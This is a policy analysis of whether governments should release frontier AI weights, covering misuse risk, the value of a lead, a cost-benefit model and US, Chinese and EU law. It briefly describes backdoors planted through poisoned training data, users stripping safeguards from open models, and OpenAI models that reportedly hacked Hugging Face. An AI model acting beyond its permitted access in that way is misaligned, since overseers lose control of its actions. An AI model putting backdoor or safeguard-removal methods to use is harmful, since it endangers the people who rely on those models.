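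These tests measure the advice a model gives, but building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. NTIA pointed out that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions exercises in which teams with language models planned biological attacks about as well as teams without them. But those models were much weaker than today's, so the exercises are poor evidence about current ones. The most useful experiment would test whether novices with a current frontier model could do difficult laboratory work that similar novices without it could not.

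OpenAI tried to measure marginal biological risk directly before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to find out what someone determined to misuse it could get from it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI accepted that the release might add some biological capability, but judged that the model was not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

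The weakness in this reasoning is its baseline, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. Each release raises the level that the next developer measures itself against, so ten releases could add a great deal of risk in total even if each added too little to give its developer a reason to stop.

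A state can avoid this drift by setting a fixed limit in advance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" that trigger stronger precautions before a red line is reached. It adds that open weights need a different margin of safety, because most protections stop working after release.

### Whether the 2024 conclusion still holds

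NTIA's conclusion still holds for a government model that is less capable than the best open model. The models that people can download have become more dangerous since 2024, but publishing another that is less capable than the best of them adds little risk.

The facts behind NTIA's conclusion are out of date for frontier models. NTIA had called the cyber risk unclear, but in July 2026 the best closed models could build attacks that no open model could, and a published version would have had no monitoring or dependable safeguards. The cyber risk therefore meets all three of NTIA's conditions. The biological case is weaker, because the tests measure knowledge and nobody has shown that a novice could turn that knowledge into a weapon. NTIA had expected that its conditions might one day be met and had asked the government to be ready to restrict access when they were, so withholding a model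 like Mythos Preview would follow its advice.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently dangerous, and that government limits on how companies develop AI are a greater threat to innovation and liberty. This is a serious objection to banning private releases, but a much weaker one to a government withholding its own weights, since that doesn't stop anyone else from publishing theirs.

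### The end of a lead

A frontier model gives its owner abilities that rivals lack, and publishing the weights ends that advantage. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warns that other countries could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially". A foreign army with the weights could train the model further on secret data and run it on a secret network, and the original developer would not know how it was used. Companies benefit too. Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5 and kept the result proprietary.

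The value of a lead is hard to estimate, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured part of it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic's rules already barred Chinese and Russian companies. The study used public records of software flaws to compare the organisations that had access with others, mainly Chinese technology firms, before and after the launch.

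The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per organisation per month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%, mostly because the total more than doubled while the number exploited did not change. This shows that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but not that there were fewer attacks.

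The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, according to a summary reproduced by Mediafax. That is still a large gain from a few months of exclusive access. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, Huawei and Lenovo could have searched their own software in the same way. Their customers, many of them outside China, would have benefited. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore value the lead more than one that counts the benefits to everybody.

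There is no comparable public measurement of the military value of a lead, but officials' actions are indirect evidence that they think it matters. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for security and "controllability" as well as openness. After Beijing proposed new export controls in October, Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was still allowing the releases but making clear that it could stop them.

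Chinese developers have become more careful as well. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and in August it planned to let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Any restriction on the weights had ended by October, when Barry was treating GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber tasks. Z.ai's caution fits the view that a developer close to the frontier has more to lose from publishing immediately than one far behind.

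CSIS argues the opposite, that open models can strengthen a country's armed forces. The Pentagon could choose among more suppliers, let one company maintain a system another built, and run models on its own secure computers. But a government that owns its model can do all this without publishing, because it can give the weights to any contractor it trusts. It would miss out only on improvements from people outside the programme.

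### Flaws that nobody can recall

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that even if a developer can correct a published model, the correction helps only the users who install it. Users can also introduce new faults by accident. The paper cites research in which further training on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safety training, so a hospital could make a model less safe while teaching it medical terms.

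*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of published models that users have altered to disable safeguards.

A hidden flaw would be worse still. Zingg and colleagues describe "backdoors", which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. An attacker can often create one by getting just a few documents into the training data, and could do this by posting them on websites that developers commonly copy. A ministry that found a backdoor in a model it ran itself could switch the model off that day. If it had published the model, it could only warn people, and attackers would also learn about the backdoor from the warning.

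Publishing can also expose the government's own systems to attack. Zingg and colleagues find that attacks on a model can be more successful when the attacker knows its weights. If a tax office relied on a published model, someone could practise on an identical copy for months before trying to fool the real system. Modest national models carry this risk too, but a frontier model is likely to operate with more independence, so misleading it is likely to do more damage.

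Even careful developers can miss dangerous behaviour before release. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, which prompted Epoch AI's analysis. OpenAI could contain its models because it still controlled them, but if it had published the weights, it could not have contained copies on other people's machines.

Careful users can protect themselves to some extent. According to Uren, DoorDash told congressional investigators that it treats all output from a Chinese open model as untrusted and surrounds the model with overlapping checks. A large company has the resources to do that, but a small business may trust a model because it was released under a government's name.

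### An illustrative model of the decision

The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the first two losses combine with the benefits of release.

Let *L* be the number of months until an equally capable model becomes openly available anyway. Let *h* be the extra harm from misuse in each of those months, *c* the monthly value of the lead, and *B* the total benefit of release, such as wider adoption, research and independence from foreign suppliers. Publishing pays if

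B > (h + c) × L

The calculation counts the downsides of publishing for only *L* months because after that anyone could download an equally capable model even if the government had not published its own. Suppose *h* is 2 points a month, *c* is 3 and *B* is 40.

| L, in months | Extra misuse | Lost lead | Total cost | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | Publish |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 40 | No difference |
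| 24 | 48 | 72 | 120 | 40 | Withhold |

A follower whose model others will match openly in four months gains 40 points by publishing and loses 20, so it publishes. A leader two years ahead would gain the same 40 points but lose 120, so it keeps the weights. The two can reach opposite decisions even if they have identical values. Publishing is worthwhile only if the lead is shorter than B / (h + c), the benefit divided by the loss per month of lead, which is eight months here.

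On these numbers, a government could publish a model that only equalled the best closed models on sale, because open models have recently matched those in roughly three to six months. A lead of 24 months would put a state programme well beyond anything companies sell. But *L* can differ from one ability to another. Barry's estimate for cyber tasks was six to seven months, which is close to the dividing line, so the same model's language skills could be safe to publish while its hacking skills were a doubtful case. The government could not release one set of skills without the other, because the weights come as a single file.

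### Where the model fails

**Rare catastrophes.** An average monthly harm hides very unlikely but enormous disasters. Suppose a release adds a 0.1% chance each month of a disaster that does 10,000 points of harm. That adds 10 points to *h*, and the follower's loss rises from 20 to (12 + 3) × 4, or 60, so it should no longer publish. If the chance is 0.01%, *h* rises by only 1 point and the loss is 24, so it should still publish. The decision therefore depends on whether the true monthly risk is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and no existing test can distinguish the two. Some governments would refuse to risk a pandemic even if the average favoured publishing.

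Nobody knows in advance how long the gap between closed and open models, *L*, will be. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. But according to AISI's measurements, the gap on cyber tasks has shrunk since 2025. It could lengthen again if China restricted its exports of open weights.

Officials who plan for the most likely outcome can underestimate the expected loss from publishing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that open developers catch up in 4 months and a 20% chance that they take 24. The average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24, or 8 months. If each month adds 5 units of loss, the expected loss is 40 units, twice what an official would estimate by assuming 4 months. A government can reduce this uncertainty by waiting to see what other developers publish, but waiting also delays the benefits.

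**Rivals' progress.** A release also helps rivals build their next models. They can study the published model, train it further or train another model on its outputs. If this brought the next generation of rival models forward by five months, and the follower lost another 5 points for each of those months, its total loss would rise from 20 to 45 and exceed the benefit. Faster progress also has benefits, for example in medicine, so *B* would rise too. A government that wants to slow a military rival and one that wants quicker cures could disagree about whether this effect is harmful.

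The formula treats *B* as a single sum, but some benefits, such as free use of a better model, arrive month by month and end when an equal open model appears. If every benefit worked like that, *L* would multiply both sides of the inequality and cancel out, and a long lead would no longer be a reason to withhold. The contrast between follower and leader therefore depends on the costs growing faster than the benefits as the lead lengthens. This is plausible for misuse, because a model two years ahead would probably have more abilities that nobody else could offer and nobody had prepared for.

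The formula also leaves out the harm from a flaw, which continues after *L* months. People may keep running a faulty model for years after a better one appears, especially if they have built a service around it.

### Replies to the case for withholding

Supporters of publication argue that defenders gain from a release too. Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals, says the low cost of open models helps companies test their own systems. In the formula, defenders' gains reduce *h* and could make it negative. For the leader in the example, publishing would be worthwhile only if *h* fell from 2 to below −1.33, so defenders would have to gain clearly more than attackers.

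Mosk's results are good evidence that defenders can benefit a lot, but those defenders had the model while most attackers did not. The study does not show what would have happened if both had received it on the same day. Companies need time to fix a flaw, and their customers need time to install the fix, which Mosk could not observe. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or soon will be able to.

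Restricted access also excludes people who could help. About 7,200 outside researchers and teams received credit for finding at least one flaw in 2024, and none of those working independently had access to Mythos Preview. Those who had specialised in the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and turned to other companies' products. A public release would have given them the best tool available. A government could get much of this benefit by admitting more researchers and countries to a controlled service before publishing anything.

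Supporters also say that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. Independent researchers need weights for some safety work, and AISI says that its model-transparency team relies on them. But weights are much harder to check than code, and Zingg and colleagues consider training data too vast to examine thoroughly enough, so a backdoor could go unnoticed even if everything were published. Any faults that inspectors find may also be hard to fix. Inspection is therefore a good reason to give weights to qualified outsiders, but a weaker reason to give them to everyone.

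The last reply is that secrecy achieves little, because spies will steal the weights or competitors will copy the model's abilities through distillation. Theft would certainly damage the lead, but a state that steals a valuable model has good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary criminals would still not have it. Even if theft destroyed the leader's whole advantage, making *c* zero, publishing would still add 2 × 24, or 48 points of misuse, against a benefit of 40. The reply is much stronger if the thief is likely to put the weights online, since *L* would then end on the day of the leak.

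Distillation is a more gradual threat, and it may not copy every ability equally well. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling American models, though this remains unproven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did badly on ExploitBench. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models restrict help with hacking, leaving an imitator few examples to learn from.

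According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A secured state project that never offered its model to the public would give imitators no outputs to copy, so its main risk would be theft.

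## Laws that let a government withhold or stop a release

If officials decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, the law they need depends on who holds the weights. They can classify a model that the government made or paid for. To stop a company from publishing a model it trained with its own money, they need a law that applies to the company, and few legislators had weights in mind when they wrote existing laws. The United States mainly has export controls, which usually exempt published material. China proposed a rule in October 2026 that would explicitly cover weights, and the European Union can require a developer to withdraw a model from its market.

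### Classification

American officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It covers only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone else produced for it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security. An official with the authority to classify must reasonably expect that disclosure would damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

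The requirement to describe the damage makes a frontier model much easier to classify than an ordinary one. An official who wanted to classify a national model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to describe the damage from publishing it when anyone can already download a stronger one. Under the order, officials should not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need. If the national model could build browser attacks that no public model could, the official could cite the test results.

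Officials must also set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If they cannot name an earlier one, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25 for especially sensitive information. Ten years is a long time for a language model, given that open models have recently caught up with closed ones within months. An official could instead set the secrecy to end when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

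Classification does little to correct a mistaken release. Once the government has declassified and released information, officials can reclassify it only if they can reasonably recover it, and nobody can recover weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A government that funds university research has to decide particularly early whether to restrict the results. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies are to use classification, and to decide whether it is needed before they award the grant. If an agency funded an American equivalent of Apertus and the model turned out better than expected, the agency could therefore find it awkward to impose secrecy at that point.

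The order does not reach a company that trains a model with its own money and staff and does no work on it for the government. (Nuclear-weapons information has a stricter law of its own.)

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work, but only through the patent system. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that disclosure *might* cause harm. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it. An inventor who breaks the order risks up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply.

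A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Companies don't normally try to patent weights, and a developer that invents a better training method can keep it as a trade secret or publish it. If it did apply for a patent and received an order, it could not disclose the method. That would probably block the release of the training code, and might also block the weights if other people could work out the method from them. A secrecy order is therefore more likely to block a fully open release than one that includes only the weights.

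Even so, secrecy orders are poorly suited to stopping the release of a model. Each order covers a single invention, but a developer may have combined hundreds of techniques, most of them already public.

### American export control and published material

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations apply to private companies whether or not they want a patent, and cover software and technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's own country.

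The regulations exclude unclassified software and technology that are "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. A company that would need a licence to send controlled software to a customer in Beijing can therefore usually avoid the requirement by publishing the software.

The Commerce Department can narrow this exclusion, however. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make the main part of a gun. Weights resemble those files because a computer can use them directly, without the user having to understand them. The department could try to write a similar exception for the most capable models, but a developer would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech, as happened earlier with encryption.

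The department came closest to a general rule on weights in January 2025, under the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to most of the world. The rule exempted every model whose weights were public, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

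### The order against Anthropic

Commerce went much further on 12 June 2026, when it directed one company, Anthropic, to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. His account relies on Anthropic and CSIS.

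The order was in force for at most 24 days, because a trade office in Shenzhen listed its withdrawal in a bulletin dated 6 July (深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026)).

A developer could not both obey an order like this and publish its weights, because anyone can download a public file and the developer cannot check their nationality. But Anthropic keeps its weights private, so the episode does not show whether the department could stop a company that wanted to publish. Such a company could point to the exclusion for published material, and the department would have to explain why the exclusion did not apply. The case is better evidence of how quickly officials can act when a particular model worries them, since they did not wait to write a general rule.

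The government's other approach in 2026 was a voluntary framework for testing models before release, which reportedly excludes open-weight models. Testing could give officials a reason to object to a release, but a voluntary scheme gives them no power to prevent one. The business group asked Congress for power to halt catastrophically risky deployments, and federal officials have no such general power.

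### China's draft rule

China keeps a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which may not be exported, and restricted technologies, which may be exported only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of the AI entries would be prohibited and 17 restricted.

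One restricted entry covers the core technology of large models. This includes weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for making training or use more efficient. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, sets out three tests, any one of which is enough to bring a model under the rule:

- **Compute.** The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
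- **Size.** It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank.** It is in the global top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, number of calls from users, safety, training efficiency or something else.

The first test sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the rescinded 2025 export rule used and that California's SB 53 still uses. It would catch few Chinese models at present. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by 20 October and that the largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10²⁶.

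The size test is far more demanding for Chinese companies, because they are short of chips and tend to build mixture-of-experts models, which can be very large without taking much compute to train. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, according to its name. It passes the size test however little text Alibaba trained it on. To reach the compute threshold, Alibaba would have to train it on 10²⁶ / (6 × 95 × 10⁹), or about 175 trillion tokens, on the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. That is more than 17 times what SK Telecom used for A.X K1.

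Some developers may also build models slightly under 2 trillion parameters to avoid the rule. That would become harder as models grew. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

Sources disagree about how the tests fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and rank tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category of information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. If so, the tests would not cover a large model trained only on ordinary web pages. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training on important data as a separate ground for control, as does *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) from another law firm, Akin. The law firms' reading is probably right, because their summaries follow the draft entry by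 entry, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that the exceptions for important data do not carry over to the entry on core technology.

### Kimi K3 and a smaller model

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of the size test, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an example of how a smaller model could still come under the rule. The table applies the tests as they would have stood in October 2026, leaving aside for now that both models' weights were already public.

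| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | No, on current estimates | No, on current estimates |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes, 2.8 trillion | No; no DeepSeek model is that large |
| Global top ten | Very likely, for coding | Yes for use, if officials accept OpenRouter's ranking |
| Licence needed | Yes | Probably |

Kimi K3 qualifies on the second row alone. It would probably also have qualified by topping a front-end coding leaderboard in July, because a specialised ability counts.

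Whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash qualifies under the draft depends entirely on the third row. Colville reports that it was the most used model on OpenRouter. The draft does not specify which rankings count, but Colville points out that Xinhua and People's Daily both cite OpenRouter to show how popular Chinese models are abroad. Officials may well accept its ranking.

However, the rank test applies at the time of export, according to Akin. Nobody outside DeepSeek could use V4.1 Flash before its release, so it could not yet have appeared in any usage ranking. Most public benchmarks have the same problem unless testers get early access. If a company publishes the weights on the day a model launches, only the model's compute and size are certain to be known beforehand. The rank test would matter more if a company sold a model as an online service for a few months before publishing the weights.

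### What happens at a first release

The draft would not affect either model's existing weights, because it exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes, so people who have downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a Chinese technology site's copy of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, repeats the exemption.

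A new model can't use this exemption, because its weights are not yet public when the developer uploads them. Under American export law, by contrast, publishing software normally takes it outside the rules. Under the Chinese draft, a developer whose model met any of the tests would need a licence before uploading the weights, and could use the exemption only afterwards. A new version would presumably need its own licence, even if it used the same published architecture, since its weights would be different.

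The ministry says that open-sourcing AI technology will qualify for "automatic licensing" and that exporters will essentially be able to file and export at once. Colville doubts it is clear yet what this means, because China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. It has used them for imported goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days. That wait would be a minor nuisance for a company that had spent months training a model. A standard licence could take much longer. In 2025, foreign buyers of Chinese rare earths faced long waits because the ministry delayed licences.

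Automatic licensing is also available only for restricted technologies, and some capable models could count as prohibited ones. One prohibited entry covers models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category. Another covers AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry presumably has specialised hacking tools in mind, but a general model might be capable enough to qualify. The draft could therefore be much stricter for a true frontier model than for Kimi K3, which lagged well behind the best American models at developing cyberattacks.

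Most other ways of selling AI abroad would be simpler than publishing the weights. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface, or run a lightweight version on their own devices, without a licence. Putting the full model on servers abroad would be an export, though automatic licensing could apply to the company's own overseas cloud. This would give a company undecided about publishing its best model another reason to keep it as a service.

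### Registration, and whether the rule is final

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry is gathering data to help decide what to license.

The registration rules don't fit open release well. They cover transfers of ownership, licences for foreign use, changes to foreign control and anything else the ministry specifies. An open-source licence lets foreigners use Chinese technology, so it arguably counts as a licence for foreign use, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of weights as an example. The registration form requires the recipient's identity and intended use of the technology, which nobody can provide for a public download. It also has a space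 for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests the ministry may have added for open-source releases.

Developers seem to have resolved the doubt by registering. On 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open-sourcing their models and authorising foreign use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) treated this as approval, but registration is not a licence, and the ministry has published no decision on the two companies. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the account named no model versions.

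MiniMax said it had registered "some recently released and upcoming models", according to a Reuters report relayed in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The upcoming models are the closest thing to a test of how a first release would work, and their registration took less than a week. A model above the thresholds might not get a licence as quickly once the rule was in force, because under the interim system companies are asked only to report what they are doing, and the ministry currently wants to reassure foreign users.

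The rule does not appear to be final. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls it a proposal, although the firm may have written the article earlier. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, they will be able to delay the release of almost any leading Chinese open-weight model. Colville expects them to monitor releases more than obstruct them, since open models are central to China's AI strategy, but the government could later change its mind and use the power.

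The draft could also push companies to publish sooner, because anything they release before the rule takes effect is exempt. ChinaTalk notes that this rewards companies for rushing out models above the thresholds. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, four days after the announcement. Nobody outside the company knows whether the draft affected the timing.

### What the EU relaxes for open models

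The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models that developers place on the European market, including those offered as free downloads. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry that published a general-purpose model would have the same duties as a company.

Open models have fewer of these duties. All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of closed models must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. An open model is exempt from preparing these documents if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it, and if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. A licence that bans commercial use would not qualify, so 11 of the government-backed projects in Chavez's count would have to check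 their terms if they offered their models in Europe.

The relief does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. All of these duties apply even if the weights are open.

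Most national models fall below the threshold. A.X K1 used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The largest Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10²⁵, which is twice the threshold.

EUROPA could fall on either side of the threshold. If all of its planned 500 billion parameters were active for every token, training would pass the threshold after 10²⁵ / (6 × 500 × 10⁹), or about 3.3 trillion tokens, a modest amount for a large model. If only 33 billion were active, as in A.X K1, Domyn could train on about 50 trillion tokens before passing it. So the EU's flagship open model may have to meet the rules for systemic risk, depending on how many parameters are active for each token, which has little to do with whether its weights are public.

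The EU AI Act does not require anyone to get permission before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the compute threshold, but it need not wait for a reply. The Commission can later require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Act set August 2026 for these powers to begin.

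The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act work much better on a closed model, because nobody can recall published weights. The duty to reduce risks before release is therefore the Act's most important provision for open weights. A provider that took it seriously might conclude that it could not publish a very dangerous model. But the provider makes that judgement first, and the Commission may learn of a bad decision only after people have downloaded the weights.

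### When the government owns the weights

To stop a private developer from releasing a model, a government needs a legal power that covers the case. It has to use that power before the developer uploads the weights, and may then have to defend the decision in court. A government that owns a model can keep it private by not releasing it. It doesn't have to classify the weights, prove that they are dangerous or announce that they exist. A citizen could request a copy under freedom of information law, but the request would probably fail for a frontier model.

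A government can withhold a model it owns without classifying it. Classification helps enforce that decision because it binds people other than the official who decides on release. An engineer who leaks classified weights commits a crime, and another agency may not pass them to a friendly company.

In some cases, however, officials would have to act to keep weights private. A company that wins state support and keeps ownership of its model can publish it unless the contract or some other law prevents it. The contractor at an American national laboratory can release software as open source unless the energy department objects within two weeks. EUROPA's backers promised openness in order to win, so Domyn would need a reason to hold the weights back.

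The contract therefore matters more than most of the laws above. South Korea's science ministry, for example, will be able to write the tender for its frontier programme so that the weights must be published by a set date unless the minister objects, or so that publication requires the minister's written consent. If officials were busy or undecided, the weights would be published under the first arrangement but not under the second.

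A single national project under security rules would almost certainly work in the second way. Publishing its weights would require declassifying them, and every agency involved could object. The official who signed the decision would be blamed for anything criminals or foreign armies later did with the model, whereas an official would be unlikely to have to explain never raising the subject.

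## How states treated earlier publicly funded technologies with military uses

The United States published the physics of the atomic bomb within days of using it, but has never published the designs. It restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, and for ten years it deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. By contrast, the Human Genome Project, which had little direct military value, aimed to put its data online within a day of producing it.

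### Nuclear weapons research

The US government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Nuclear Museum says the report described the secret laboratories and production sites and explained fission and the chain reaction, the physical processes behind the bomb.

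Smyth's reason for publishing resembles the taxpayers' argument for open weights. In his preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, he wrote that citizens are responsible for national policy and can make wise decisions about it only if they are informed. He wrote the report for scientists and engineers, who could explain the subject to everyone else.

The Smyth Report left out most of what a bomb-maker would need. It covered the physics, much of which foreign scientists already knew, far more fully than the chemistry and engineering. In a foreword quoted in Rocky Flats Facts' *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saw no reason to keep its administrative history and basic science from the public, but he warned of severe penalties for anyone who sought or disclosed more. President Truman made the final decision to publish,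 according to Smyth's account on the website of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Smyth recalled that the first version omitted its intended title, "Atomic Bombs", for secrecy.

Congress then put the secrecy into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made the sharing of scientific information subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The Act created a category called Restricted Data for information on how to make atomic weapons, produce their fuel or generate power from it. *Security Classification of Information* describes this as a continuation of the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". The law favoured openness outside that category. *Control of Information*, a description of the Atomic Energy Commission's policy, explains that research contracts could not stop scientists from sharing information that the law let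 them share.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but it lost access to most of the results and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, had tested one in 1949.

By 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted American companies to build reactors at home and sell them abroad. A new Atomic Energy Act that year let companies own reactors under licence. It still barred the exchange of Restricted Data with other countries until enforceable international safeguards existed, except under formal agreements, according to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*. Officials also had to keep reviewing their secrets and declassify whatever they could publish "without undue risk", a duty that remains in *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. At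 a conference in Geneva in 1955, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union disclosed a great deal about reactors, though the United States still keeps its weapon designs secret.

### Strong encryption

Public money paid for much of modern encryption, both in intelligence agencies and at universities. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. Researchers at Stanford and MIT, some of them with grants from the US Navy and the National Science Foundation, found the same methods independently and announced them in 1976 and 1977.

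The American government could not take back published mathematics, so it restricted exports of encryption software, which it treated as a munition. In the 1990s it generally let companies export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Netscape, an early web browser, therefore came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French student decrypted a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using idle computers at his institute and elsewhere.

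The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed encryption to protect card payments.

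President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for source code violated free speech, but it withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review. Developers could publish source code if they notified the government.

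### GPS

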